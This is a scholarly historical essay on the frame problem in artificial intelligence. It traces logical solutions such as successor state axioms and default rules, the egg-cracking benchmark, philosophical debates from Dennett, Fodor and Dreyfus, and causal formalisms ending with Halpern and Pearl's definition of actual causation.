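The facts in z go from S0 to S2 in two steps, however many there are. This works like STRIPS's add and delete lists, but within classical logic and without a complete list of what is true. An earlier scheme with one axiom per action achieved the same saving only if the author could specify everything that held at the start. Thielscher showed how to produce his axioms mechanically from ordinary effect axioms and proved the result essentially equivalent to Reiter's. The method covers actions with a definite outcome and a limited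 number of effects. When a relevant fact is unknown, such as whether the milk is poisoned, the program still has to consider each case.

By then, Hayes doubted that any of this was necessary. *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* (Sandewall, 1997) helped to start an online debate in which participants argued over his complaint that the frame problem was an artefact of the situation calculus, which he had helped to invent. Hayes asked why the problem had not troubled people working on language, qualitative physics or industrial planning. Shanahan answered that it arises in any logic that describes the effects of actions, including the event calculus and apparently Hayes's own histories. Reiter answered that planners and qualitative physicists avoided it by assuming complete information, as STRIPS did. He challenged Hayes to produce a theory of planning with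 incomplete information that did not need a solution to the frame problem. Reiter's answer seems right for robots, which need sensors because they do not already know everything about their surroundings.

### The frame default, after all

Reiter's frame default of 1980 had meanwhile fallen out of favour without anyone having tried it. In 2015 Lifschitz described how it came back into use, starting with a 1987 discovery about Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules. A Prolog rule can include the condition "not p", which succeeds if the program tries to prove p and fails. Such a rule corresponds to one of Reiter's defaults. "Conclude r if p, and not q" means "if p holds and it is consistent to assume that q is false, conclude r". Partial implementations of default logic had therefore already existed when Reiter published it, but nobody had thought of using Prolog that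 way.

To write the example of Alice and Bob as such a program, one has to change the effect axiom. "Whoever enters is in the room afterwards" was an implication in classical logic, and these programs have no place for implications. It becomes an inference rule, a default with nothing to check for consistency:

```
as an implication:   Enter(x) → In1(x)
as a rule:           Enter(x) / In1(x)
```

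Given this rule and the frame defaults, Prolog answers that Bob and Alice are both in the room.

Writing the effect of an action as an inference rule instead of an implication is enough to solve the Yale shooting problem. With situation numbers as subscripts, the implication for the shot is loaded2 → ¬alive3. An implication also works in reverse, so if Fred is alive in S3, the gun was not loaded in S2. This allows an unwanted extension, in which the frame default for *alive* gives alive3, the implication then gives ¬loaded2, and that blocks the default by which the gun would have stayed loaded. The rule loaded2 / ¬alive3 works only from left to right. If it replaces the implication, nothing can produce ¬loaded2, so the gun stays loaded, the rule applies and Fred is dead in the only extension. The inference rule thus treats the two sides of the arrow differently, a distinction McCarthy had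 asked for in 1986.

However, the rule by itself no longer supports the reverse inference, which is sometimes wanted. For example, someone who learns that Fred survived the shot should be able to conclude that the gun was not loaded. Programmers usually recover such conclusions by writing programs that generate possible histories and discard those that conflict with the observations. Answer set solvers, such as smodels, dlv and clingo, are built for this kind of search. They can also handle programs with several extensions, such as the pair of rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", which has two. Prolog runs on this pair until it exhausts its memory.

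### Beyond one action at a time

In the shooting story, actions happen one at a time and each has a definite effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a full solution must also cope with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Researchers later handled many indirect effects with causal rules.

Simultaneous actions are difficult for frame axioms because a combination of actions can have effects that neither has alone. A robot keeps hold of its box while walking unless it lets go at the same time. Schubert handled this by treating "walk while dropping" as a composite action and applying closure axioms to its parts. In 1997 Reiter listed extensions of the situation calculus for concurrency, continuous processes, natural events such as balls colliding, and actions that give a robot information.

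To illustrate uncertain outcomes, Shanahan uses a variant of the shooting story in which somebody spins the chamber of the gun, as in Russian roulette. After the spin, the gun may or may not be loaded. A new predicate, *Releases*, exempts the fluent *loaded* from the law of inertia after the spin. The axioms then correctly imply neither that the victim survives nor that he dies. But Shanahan points out that nothing constrains the fluent once it is released, so the axioms also wrongly allow the gun to switch between loaded and unloaded many times before anybody fires. He recommends another method for such cases.

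Some things change even when nobody acts on them. In his statement for the 1997 debate, Lifschitz gave the examples of a bank balance, which grows by a formula, and a guitar string, which soon falls silent. In his action language C, an author declares which fluents follow the law of inertia and writes other rules for the rest. C allowed simultaneous actions and uncertain outcomes, but Lifschitz did not know how to use it to express continuous time or one action causing another. Each formalism could handle most of the phenomena that researchers wanted to represent, but seldom all of them together.

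Elaboration tolerance, the ease with which a formal description takes in a new circumstance without being rewritten, is harder to judge. Suppose that Fred's friend can now unload the gun. The event calculus needs one new formula, that unloading terminates *loaded*, and circumscription rules out unstated effects. With successor state axioms, the change requires adding one effect axiom and regenerating the axiom for *Loaded*. Both changes are quick, but others are more serious. If the force of the trigger pull begins to matter, the action *shoot* needs another argument, and every formula that mentions it has to change.

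Hayes made the point with what he called the Cruel and Unusual Yale Shooting Problem, which is also on Miller and Morgenstern's page. Somebody loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills an earthenware cup with a volatile poison, and later uses it on Fred, a turkey in this version. In between, the object is left undisturbed for five minutes, kept at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit for five minutes, left on a table in a public place for two years, locked in a safe for two years, dipped in a bucket of water, or put through a ten-ton stamping mill. The three objects and six events make 18 stories. After two years in a safe, the gun is probably still loaded, but the iron is certainly cold. The law of inertia gives the right answer for only some of the stories, and identifying them requires knowledge of guns, heat and poison.

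### Cracking an egg

Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, observed that published examples were mainly tiny domains, each designed to bring out one particular problem. Miller and Morgenstern used their page to encourage researchers to try something bigger. A good solution had to contain theories that could be reused for other problems, and it had to handle many variants of the problem it addressed. They advised researchers who met no difficulties to be suspicious of their results.

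The best-known problem came from Ernest Davis in September 1997. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart with his fingers. The contents fall gently into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and he is left holding the shell. A theory should entail this and also give sensible answers to questions like these:

- What if he brings the egg down very fast, or very slowly?
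- What if he lays the egg in the bowl and presses steadily on it?
- What if the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of soft clay or loose-leaf paper?
- What if the egg is hard-boiled, or is really a coconut or an M&M?

Davis valued such variants because a program can have a canned answer to a question its builder foresaw. In *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis 1998), he wrote that exploring variants seems to be the easiest way to show the depth of our understanding. He doubted that people could yet solve most of the problems on the page, including the one about the egg, without simplifying them considerably. The exceptions were the surprise birthday present and the first half of a problem about wolves and rabbits.

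Three logicians tried to solve the egg-cracking problem. Lifschitz presented a solution in 1998, and Leora Morgenstern published a 52-page journal article on hers in 2001. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, her set of axioms was larger than those for toy problems like the Yale shooting problem but much smaller than Cyc, a size that she thought allowed for reusable theories. Shanahan published a 25-page solution in 2004 that used the event calculus. All three described how an egg is cracked successfully. Morgenstern had particular trouble with the flowing and falling, because it is hard to state in logic how a liquid moves from a shell to a bowl.

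The three solutions did not handle the variants well. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, called all three brittle under elaboration. Kunze and Beetz (2015), in *Envisioning the qualitative effects of robot manipulation actions using simulation-based projections*, wrote that handling variants with Lifschitz's or Morgenstern's solution required extending the underlying theory. Both pairs were promoting rival methods, and neither reported trying each theory on each variant, so it is unclear exactly how much each could handle.

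A later formalisation helps show why variants of the egg-cracking problem are so difficult. In *Image Schema Combinations and Complex Events*, Hedblom, Kutz and colleagues found the earlier solutions long and complex, and divided cracking an egg into ten scenes, such as the egg moving towards the bowl, the edge of the bowl blocking it, the shell splitting and the contents leaving the shell. Their formula fits on a few lines, but in it the egg always splits after the bowl has blocked it, so a tap too gentle to crack the shell contradicts the theory. They acknowledged that the formula covers only the successful case and leaves out force, which they proposed to get from a physics simulation. Other variants need other additions, including a distinction between solid and liquid contents for the hard-boiled egg, facts about shape and orientation for the upside-down bowl, and a comparison of the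 strength of paper and eggshell for the paper bowl.

Hardly any of this difficulty comes from the frame problem. The event calculus can already infer that the bowl stays where it is until something moves it. The theories lacked knowledge of effects, such as how hard a blow has to be to crack a shell without crushing it. Successor state axioms and circumscription both assume that such knowledge has already been supplied.

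Johnston and Williams built physics into their program, Slick, from the start. It represented an eggshell as 60 points joined by 90 breakable links, and applied simple laws of motion to them at short intervals. When the simulated egg hit a table, some of the links broke and a crack spread along the shell, although nobody had written a rule about cracks. They reported handling a faster blow, a smaller bowl or a chocolate egg by changing numbers. Missing knowledge was also easy to spot. Before they added friction, for example, an egg slid across the floor for ever. But they had no standard measure of elaboration tolerance, so their claim to have done better than the logicians rests on their own experience with both methods. They found adjusting the stiffness and breaking points until the egg behaved properly the most tedious part of the work.

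A simulation can't run without a value for every such number, whereas a logical theory can support conclusions from only the fact that the egg is somewhere in the kitchen. Slick could simulate several possibilities as separate scenarios, but someone had to supply them. Kunze and Beetz, whose robot made pancakes, therefore combined the methods. They simulated the robot's actions in detail and translated the results into first-order logic statements about what was true during which interval, which the robot could query. The robot could then check whether pouring from a certain height would spill the mix without anyone having written an axiom about spilling.

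## 1978 to 2013: the philosophers' frame problem

Philosophers took up the frame problem while logicians were still looking for a solution, and they used the name for a wider question that wasn't specific to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first significant discussion to 1978, when Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them after it acts, so that they remain "roughly faithful to the world". In 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun an action. Successor state axioms entail the right conclusions about what an action changes, but a robot with a million beliefs also has to find the few relevant ones in time to act.

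### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett explained the question with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but does not work out that the bomb will come along with the battery.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as it starts to prove that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The next model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

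R1 ran into the ramification problem, since it missed an indirect effect of its action. R1D1 would have found that effect eventually, but had no way to look for the important effects first. R2D1 could tell what was relevant, but only by examining every implication, which took as long as R1D1's proofs. Dennett concluded that a robot must be able to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. He quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, who argued that adding axioms about relevance would not help. Classical logic is monotonic, so these axioms would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems about their irrelevance.

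Dennett thought earlier philosophers had missed the problem because the knowledge involved is too banal to notice. Making a turkey sandwich and pouring a beer requires knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He estimated that people know trillions of such things. He doubted that a small set of axioms could entail them all, because so many are logically independent of one another.

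Dennett disagreed with people who thought this was only the old problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about the future. R1D1 could already have the correct probability for every effect of its plan, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to pick out the one about the bomb in time. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", Dennett wrote, unless its design lets it find the right knowledge when it needs it.

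### The logicians reply

McCarthy responded in an informal note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He agreed with much of the essay, but wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and use McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the wider one. He also thought that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. Hanks and McDermott challenged that view a year later with the Yale shooting problem.

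McCarthy's main objection was that an encyclopedia cannot walk: besides knowledge, a robot needs a mechanism that reasons from the knowledge to a decision and then acts on it. He had proposed such a program in 1958 and admitted that nobody had yet built one. As an easier start, he suggested a "Missouri program", presumably named after the Show-Me State, that would only check arguments from elsewhere, such as an argument that Dennett's steps would produce a sandwich. The program would not have to find a plan, but it would still have to know what to check for. R1's plan would have passed if the program had checked only whether the battery would leave the room.

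According to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original problem. In his 1987 paper "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", McDermott pointed out that most AI programs already followed what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Like STRIPS, they left each fact as it was unless an action was listed as changing it, so they spent no time on the unchanged facts.

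The strategy is fast, but it goes wrong if the program overlooks a change. In Dennett's example, he carries a plate of turkey from the kitchen to a table. If the description of the action mentions only the plate, the program concludes that the turkey is still in the kitchen. McDermott argued in the strategy's defence that people also fail to foresee consequences they had enough information to work out, as novice chess players often do.

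Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, separates three problems that the two sides had treated as one. The logical problem is the one McCarthy and Hayes named in 1969. The computational problem is how to work out an action's consequences without going through everything it leaves unchanged. The epistemological problem is how a robot could ever establish that it has revised every belief that needs revising, when relevance depends on context. Successor state axioms address the logical problem, and the sleeping dog strategy addresses the computational one. McDermott and Hayes were right that solving the logical problem need not solve the epistemological one, but anyone who wants to build Dennett's robot has to deal with both.

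### Fodor: anything may be relevant

Fodor doubted that computation could explain how people decide what to believe. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), he contrasted such thinking with reflexes and perception, which use only a limited part of what a person knows. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that he would never hurt you. Deciding what to believe can draw on anything you know, and Fodor compared it to scientific discovery, in which evidence may come from an unexpected field. He dismissed AI's attempts to break thinking into specialised routines as "jumped-up habits".

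Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives an example using Dennett's robots. The temperature outside the room normally has nothing to do with whether to pull out the wagon. But if it were minus 100 °C, the cold would freeze the bomb and the plan would be safe. Fodor's argument from such cases runs roughly as follows:

1. To decide rationally what to believe, a thinker has to take account of the relevant evidence it has.
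2. Any belief may be relevant to any other, depending on what else the thinker believes.
3. A computation can finish in a reasonable time only if something limits in advance which beliefs it may use.
4. So no computation can decide rationally what to believe in a reasonable time.

As it stands, the argument fails, because a computation does not need such a limit to be fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a web search for "banana" and "mandolin". A search engine can find the pages containing both words among several billion in a fraction of a second. Any page could be a result, but the engine does not read them all, because it has already built an index. Shanahan adds that this does not explain how a thinker would know to look up bananas and mandolins.

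Fodor's standard of rationality is also too high. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, imagine choosing a dinner for Granny. You decide on osso buco because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You forget that she once said good veal is impossible to find these days. You have ignored relevant evidence, but your choice was reasonable. Their view is a form of bounded rationality, in which good reasoning weighs the benefit of considering more evidence against the time and effort it takes.

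Sperber and Wilson define relevance in the same terms. Information is more relevant the more it changes what you believe and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose you have a lottery ticket that could win $10, $500 or $1,000. Hearing that you have won $500 is more relevant than hearing that you have won one of the three prizes, because it tells you more. It is also more relevant than hearing that exactly one of two claims is true: that your ticket did not win $500, or that 49 is not the square root of 2207. The second claim is true, because 49 squared is 2401, so you must have won $500, but working that out takes more effort.

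Fodor compared the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson answer that people have several lines of thought going at once, and that attention shifts away from those that are no longer producing much. The mind can start with what is easiest to notice or remember, and does not have to calculate how relevant anything is, because evolution and learning have made people attend to things that are often important, such as sudden noises. Noticing a snake, for instance, brings to mind what you know about snakes.

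Fodor objected in later books that limiting the search does not explain how to choose the right limits. This is a fair objection to anyone who mentions shortcuts without describing them. Sperber and Wilson do describe some, but these depend on memory already being well organised, and Sperber and Wilson say they have no theory of memory of their own. How people find relevant knowledge so quickly therefore remains unexplained. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, regard this as a puzzle for further research, not as proof that computation cannot achieve it.

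They also examine a different argument that Fodor published in 2000. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Fodor argued that computation depends only on the form of a thought, which is the same in both plans, and so cannot account for the difference. But a fixed property can have different effects in different places. For example, adding a five-word sentence to a text makes the total number of words odd if it was even before, and even if it was odd. In the same way, a program can compare a fixed statement about the wind with each plan and get different results.

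### Dreyfus: a regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought the frame problem arose from a mistaken picture of intelligence. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A programmer might therefore list what is relevant in each context. Dreyfus argued that this leads to "a regress of contexts":

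1. Which features of a situation are relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise a context only from features that it has already selected as relevant.
3. To select those features, it must first recognise a broader context, and so on without end.
4. So a program that works this way can never begin.

Gryz illustrates the regress with a drawing of a face, in which two dots count as eyes only if you have already recognised the face. But the dots are also part of the evidence that it is a face, and a program can interpret the dots and the whole drawing together and keep the combination that fits best. Recognition also doesn't always have to start from a broader context. A sudden noise gets attention in almost any context, and a program can have fixed responses to certain cues. McCarthy's note makes a similar point about a different regress, in which each use of a rule of logic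 seems to need another rule to justify it. He wrote that people can go on giving justifications, but that he uses the rule because of the way he is built.

Fixed cues can stop the regress, but they will sometimes lead to mistakes. Minsky and Roger Schank had proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, so that a program could predict what would normally happen and detect relevant departures. Dennett thought such programs did well when events fitted their stereotypes, or variations the designer had anticipated, but otherwise behaved like insects following a rigid routine. Followers of Dreyfus could point out that classical AI's successes had come in narrow domains such as chess, where programmers knew in advance what might be relevant. These are good reasons to doubt particular designs, but they do not show that every design must fail.

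Dreyfus believed that people rely more on bodily skills and familiarity with the world than on stored facts. Rodney Brooks of MIT was then building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, but Dreyfus thought they avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Dreyfus did not explain how familiarity lets people work out what is relevant in a new situation, so his account, like his opponents', was incomplete.

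### Fodor's fridgeons

Fodor's other argument was directed at the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off therefore changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. The argument goes like this:

1. The law of inertia is a reasonable default only if most properties stay the same when something happens.
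2. Whether most properties stay the same depends on which properties one counts.
3. If one counts properties like being a fridgeon, even flicking a switch changes an enormous number of things.
4. So the law of inertia needs a reason for leaving such properties out, and logic does not supply one.

Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". As far as the logical problem goes, he had a point, because fridgeons are easy to describe:

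```
Fridgeon(x, s) ≡ Particle(x) ∧ On(fridge, s)
```

This formula covers every particle, so a theory that treats being a fridgeon as a derived property needs a successor state axiom only for whether the fridge is on. If a program such as STRIPS stored each particle's status as a primitive fact, switching off the fridge would require a deletion for every particle.

But the builder still has to choose the primitive properties, and Fodor was right that the law of inertia depends on that choice. In the household with 20 actions and 50 fluents, only 60 of the 1,000 action-fluent pairs involved a change, because the author had picked fluents that few actions affect. Shanahan compares Fodor's argument to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so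 induction also works only with a suitable choice of predicates.

Sperber and Wilson suggest a reason to leave fridgeons out. Nothing useful follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas learning that food is in a fridge lets you infer that it will keep longer and taste different, because you know something about what refrigeration does. Gryz objects that Fodor could make his point without odd predicates. Elementary particles change location far more often than anyone switches a fridge on or off, and people ignore this because it hardly ever matters to what they are doing. He concludes that Fodor's argument comes down to Dennett's problem of relevance. That seems right for a person choosing what to put in a knowledge base, but a program that had to invent its own predicates would also need some way to tell useful ones from fridgeons.

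### Finding the relevant statements among millions

For a project like Cyc, which had about a million general assertions by 1995, deciding which assertions were relevant was a practical problem. A program that examined every assertion before each step would have the same problem as R1D1. Conclusions also tend to depend on several statements, and a million statements form about 500 billion pairs. At a million pairs a second, a program would need nearly six days to check them all.

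An index avoids most of this work. Given the words "wagon" and "bomb", a program can quickly retrieve every statement that mentions either. But R1 needed the rule that whatever is on a thing moves with it, which mentions neither. The program could find this rule through two facts, that the bomb is *on* the wagon and that pulling is a way of moving something, if somebody had entered both. Each fact leads to many other statements, so the program also needs a way to decide which links to follow first. Microtheories can narrow the search, but only once the program has picked a suitable one.

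Adding knowledge can also make a system worse. McCarthy observed in his note that most programs then worked because their builders had debugged each program's particular set of facts. A program that had drawn only true conclusions might start drawing false ones after someone added another true fact. He wanted people to be able to tell a program something without understanding how it worked, which matters a great deal when dozens of people add to the same knowledge base.

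Missing a relevant statement is more harmful in default reasoning than in classical logic. A classical theorem prover that misses a statement may fail to answer a question, but the conclusions it reaches still follow from its axioms. A program that uses defaults may give a wrong answer because it has not found the exception. In the example of Fred, the Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque at home because the rule about Vitoria is more specific than the rule about Spaniards. If it ran out of time after finding only the rule about Spaniards, it would conclude that he speaks Spanish.

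## 1986 to 2018: attempts to formalise causation

McCarthy concluded from the Yale shooting problem in 1986 that the arrow of classical logic does not mean that one thing is the reason for another, and that researchers might have to represent causality explicitly. Over the next three decades, many did. Some wanted theories of action to yield indirect effects, such as the spoon coming out of the cupboard with the cup. Others wanted to define actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused, so that a program could explain what had happened or work out who was responsible.

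### Why "if" does not mean "causes"

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, thought that people who wrote default rules were mixing up two kinds. Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, a paper he revised for a journal in 1988, used the example of a lawn:

```
Sprinkler → Wet
Wet → Rain
```

If the sprinkler was on last night, the grass is wet, and if the grass is wet, it probably rained. Both defaults are reasonable, but together they imply that if the sprinkler was on, it probably rained. Both rules are written with the same arrow, although the first goes from a cause to its effect and the second from an effect to a likely cause.

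An author could add "unless the sprinkler was on" to the rain rule, and another exception for every other way a lawn can get wet. Pearl pointed out that such exceptions also block reasonable inferences. Suppose a knowledge base contains the default that if Joe can read, he is over seven. Learning that Joe's father is a professor of English makes it likely that Joe can read, but is no evidence of his age. If the author makes an exception for professors' children, the rule won't apply even after somebody tests Joe and finds that he reads like a ten-year-old, which is good evidence of his age whatever his father does.

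Pearl proposed to label each rule as causal (→c) or evidential (→e), and to record whether each belief rests on evidence or is only a prediction. Three combinations are allowed:

```
P →c Q,  P is a prediction     gives   Q as a prediction
P →c Q,  P rests on evidence   gives   Q as a prediction
P →e Q,  P rests on evidence   gives   Q on evidence
```

He left out the fourth, in which an evidential rule starts from a prediction. If the program knows only that the sprinkler was on, wet grass is a prediction. It can then predict wet shoes, but it cannot infer rain. If somebody reports that the grass looks cold and shiny, the belief that it is wet rests on evidence, and the program can infer rain.

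The labels do not determine what to conclude when the sprinkler was on and the grass looks shiny. The sprinkler already explains the wet grass, so there is little reason left to suspect rain, just as a driver who knows that the starter motor has burned out stops suspecting the battery. But a known cause should not always block other conclusions, as in Joe's case. A burned-out starter makes it practically certain that the car won't start, whereas having a professor for a father only improves a child's chances of reading early. Pearl thought that a system needed at least a rough measure of how strong its rules were to tell such cases apart.

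A question-answering program has to distinguish causes from evidence and logical implication when people ask for more than facts. Someone who asks "Why is the grass wet?" wants a cause, so "because it is shiny" is a bad answer, even though shininess is good evidence that the grass is wet. Someone who asks "What if I dried the grass?" wants to know the effect of an action. In classical logic, "if it rained, the grass is wet" entails "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". That inference is sound for someone who sees that the grass is dry, but drying the grass does not change whether it rained. To answer "Who is to blame?", the program must pick out one event from several that could each have had the same result.

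### Causal rules for indirect effects

Researchers at first tried to derive indirect effects from state constraints, which are formulas that hold in every situation. Fangzhen Lin's example is a suitcase that springs open when both of its latches are up:

```
Up(L1, s) ∧ Up(L2, s) → Open(s)
```

At the start, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. Somebody lifts latch 2. The suitcase should now open, but the constraint would also hold if latch 1 dropped and the suitcase stayed closed. Each outcome involves one change besides the lifting of latch 2, so the law of inertia doesn't determine which one occurs.

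Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints of this kind are too weak because they mention only which fluents are true. He added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which the formula need not specify, causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. For the suitcase the theory contains:

```
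Caused(Up(L2), true, do(lift(L2), s))
Up(L1, s) ∧ Up(L2, s) → Caused(Open, true, s)
```

Whatever is caused to be true is true. Minimising *Caused* leaves only the causes that the rules produce, and a fluent with no cause keeps its old value. Lifting latch 2 causes it to be up. No rule causes latch 1 to drop, so it stays up, which rules out the unwanted outcome. Both latches are then up, which causes the suitcase to open.

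In an online review discussion, Peter Grünwald complained that it was unclear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to count as "caused". This is a fair criticism of Lin's predicate as an account of causation, but for deriving indirect effects the predicate only has to mark the direction in which a change can spread. Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997) uses a similar device for a lamp that is on when two switches are closed. A plain constraint allows closing one switch to open the other, and Thielscher's causal relationships rule this out by specifying which change causes which.

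McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, built a whole formalism on the distinction. Their rule F ⇒ G means that if F is true, there is a cause for G. With numbered moments instead of situations, the suitcase needs rules like these:

```
Up1(t) ∧ Up2(t) ⇒ Open(t)
Lift2(t) ⇒ Up2(t+1)
Up1(t) ∧ Up1(t+1) ⇒ Up1(t+1)
```

The last of these is the law of inertia for latch 1. If the latch was up and still is, its earlier position counts as the cause. Other rules do the same for the remaining fluents, and exempt the starting facts and the choice of actions from needing a cause. To test a possible history, one collects the right-hand sides of all the rules whose left-hand sides are true in it. The history is acceptable only if these determine every fact in it. Every fact has a cause in the history where the suitcase opens. McCain and Turner's test rejects the history where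 latch 1 drops, because no rule gives a cause for the latch being down.

The same language could express simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and things that change by themselves. In *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, Enrico Giunchiglia and others later extended it to fluents with more than two values, such as an object's location. Lin went on to write a program that compiled direct effects and causal rules into successor state axioms, so an author no longer had to work out the indirect effects before applying Reiter's method.

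In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak found that all the main approaches based on causal rules failed when an effect was both indirect and uncertain, as when dropping a tray may or may not break the glass on it. They proposed a weaker relation in which an action *allows* a fluent to change without forcing it to.

### Structural equations

Pearl meanwhile turned from default rules to equations, which economists and geneticists had used to describe causes since the 1920s. In a structural causal model each variable inside the model has one equation that determines its value from other variables. Background variables get their values from outside. For the lawn:

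```
Wet   = Rain ∨ Sprinkler
Shoes = Wet
```

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The variable on the left depends on those on the right, but not the other way round. To find out what would happen if somebody made the grass wet with a hose, you replace the equation for *Wet* with Wet = true. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it do(Wet = true). The shoes get wet, but *Rain* keeps its value. In a probabilistic model, seeing that the grass is wet raises the probability that it rained, but making it wet does not, so P(Rain | do(Wet = true)) = P(Rain).

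One of Pearl's examples shows why ordinary formulas cannot carry this information. Here are two electronic circuits with inputs X and Z:

| Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|
| Y = X ∨ Z | W = ¬(X ∨ Z) |
| W = ¬Y | Y = ¬W |

The two columns are logically equivalent, since they are true for exactly the same values of all four variables. But if an engineer forces Y to be false, W becomes true in circuit 1, where it depends on Y, and does not change in circuit 2.

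Questions about what would have happened take three steps. In another of Pearl's examples, a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal and two riflemen fire:

```
Signal = Order     A = Signal     B = Signal     Dead = A ∨ B
```

To work out whether a dead prisoner would be alive if rifleman A had not fired, we first infer from his death that at least one rifleman fired, so the captain signalled and the court gave the order. We then replace A's equation with A = false and work forwards with the order still in place. The captain signals, B fires and the prisoner still dies. By the same method, if the court had *not* given the order and A had fired on his own initiative, the prisoner would have died and B would not have fired.

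STRIPS replaces facts, so the author has to list every fact that changes. Pearl replaces equations instead, and solving the remaining ones gives the indirect effects. His method also resembles McCain and Turner's causal rules. The equation Open = Up1 ∧ Up2 amounts to two of their rules, one giving a cause for the suitcase to be open when both latches are up and the other a cause for it to be closed otherwise. The second rule is wrong for most suitcases, which stay open if somebody pushes a latch down again. McCain and Turner could omit it and let inertia keep the lid open. A structural model has no built-in notion of time or inertia, so its author would have to add variables for each moment.

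### Who broke the bottle?

An equation describes what generally depends on what, but it is harder to say what caused one particular event. David Hume suggested in 1748 that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and lawyers use a similar "but for" test. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown hers. The "but for" test therefore implies that neither child's throw caused the bottle to shatter.

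Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the idea that effects depend on their causes, but allowed the dependence to show up only when some other part of the story is held fixed. Joseph Halpern, of Cornell, simplified their definition in 2015. In that version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is another value for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had had that other value while the variables in W kept the values they really had.
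3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. (This matters when X stands for several variables.)

A model of the story needs variables for the hits as well as the throws:

```
SuzyHits  = SuzyThrows
BillyHits = BillyThrows ∧ ¬SuzyHits
Shatters  = SuzyHits ∨ BillyHits
```

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered. Suppose W contains only *BillyHits*, whose actual value was false because Billy's rock flew through empty air. If Suzy does not throw and *BillyHits* stays false, the bottle survives. Her throw is a single variable with no smaller part, so it was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits if he does not throw, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that.

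The result depends on the two variables for hits. In a simpler model with the single equation Shatters = SuzyThrows ∨ BillyThrows, the children's throws are interchangeable, so no definition could pick out Suzy's as the cause. The 2015 version counts the two throws together as a cause in this model, but neither throw by itself. Halpern and Pearl illustrate this structure with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match alone would have started.

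Earlier versions let the variables in W take values they had not really had, which proved too liberal. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003. A helper loads Bob's gun, but Bob never fires it, and the prisoner dies because Carl fires his own gun:

```
Dead = (HelperLoads ∧ BobFires) ∨ CarlFires
```

Under the 2001 definition, loading Bob's gun was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if Bob had fired and Carl had not. The 2005 version also required that the outcome still follow from the supposed cause when only some of these imaginary changes are made. If only Carl's action is changed, nobody fires and the prisoner lives even though the helper loaded the gun, so loading it no longer counts as a cause. In 2015, Halpern reached the same answer more simply by restricting W to its actual values.

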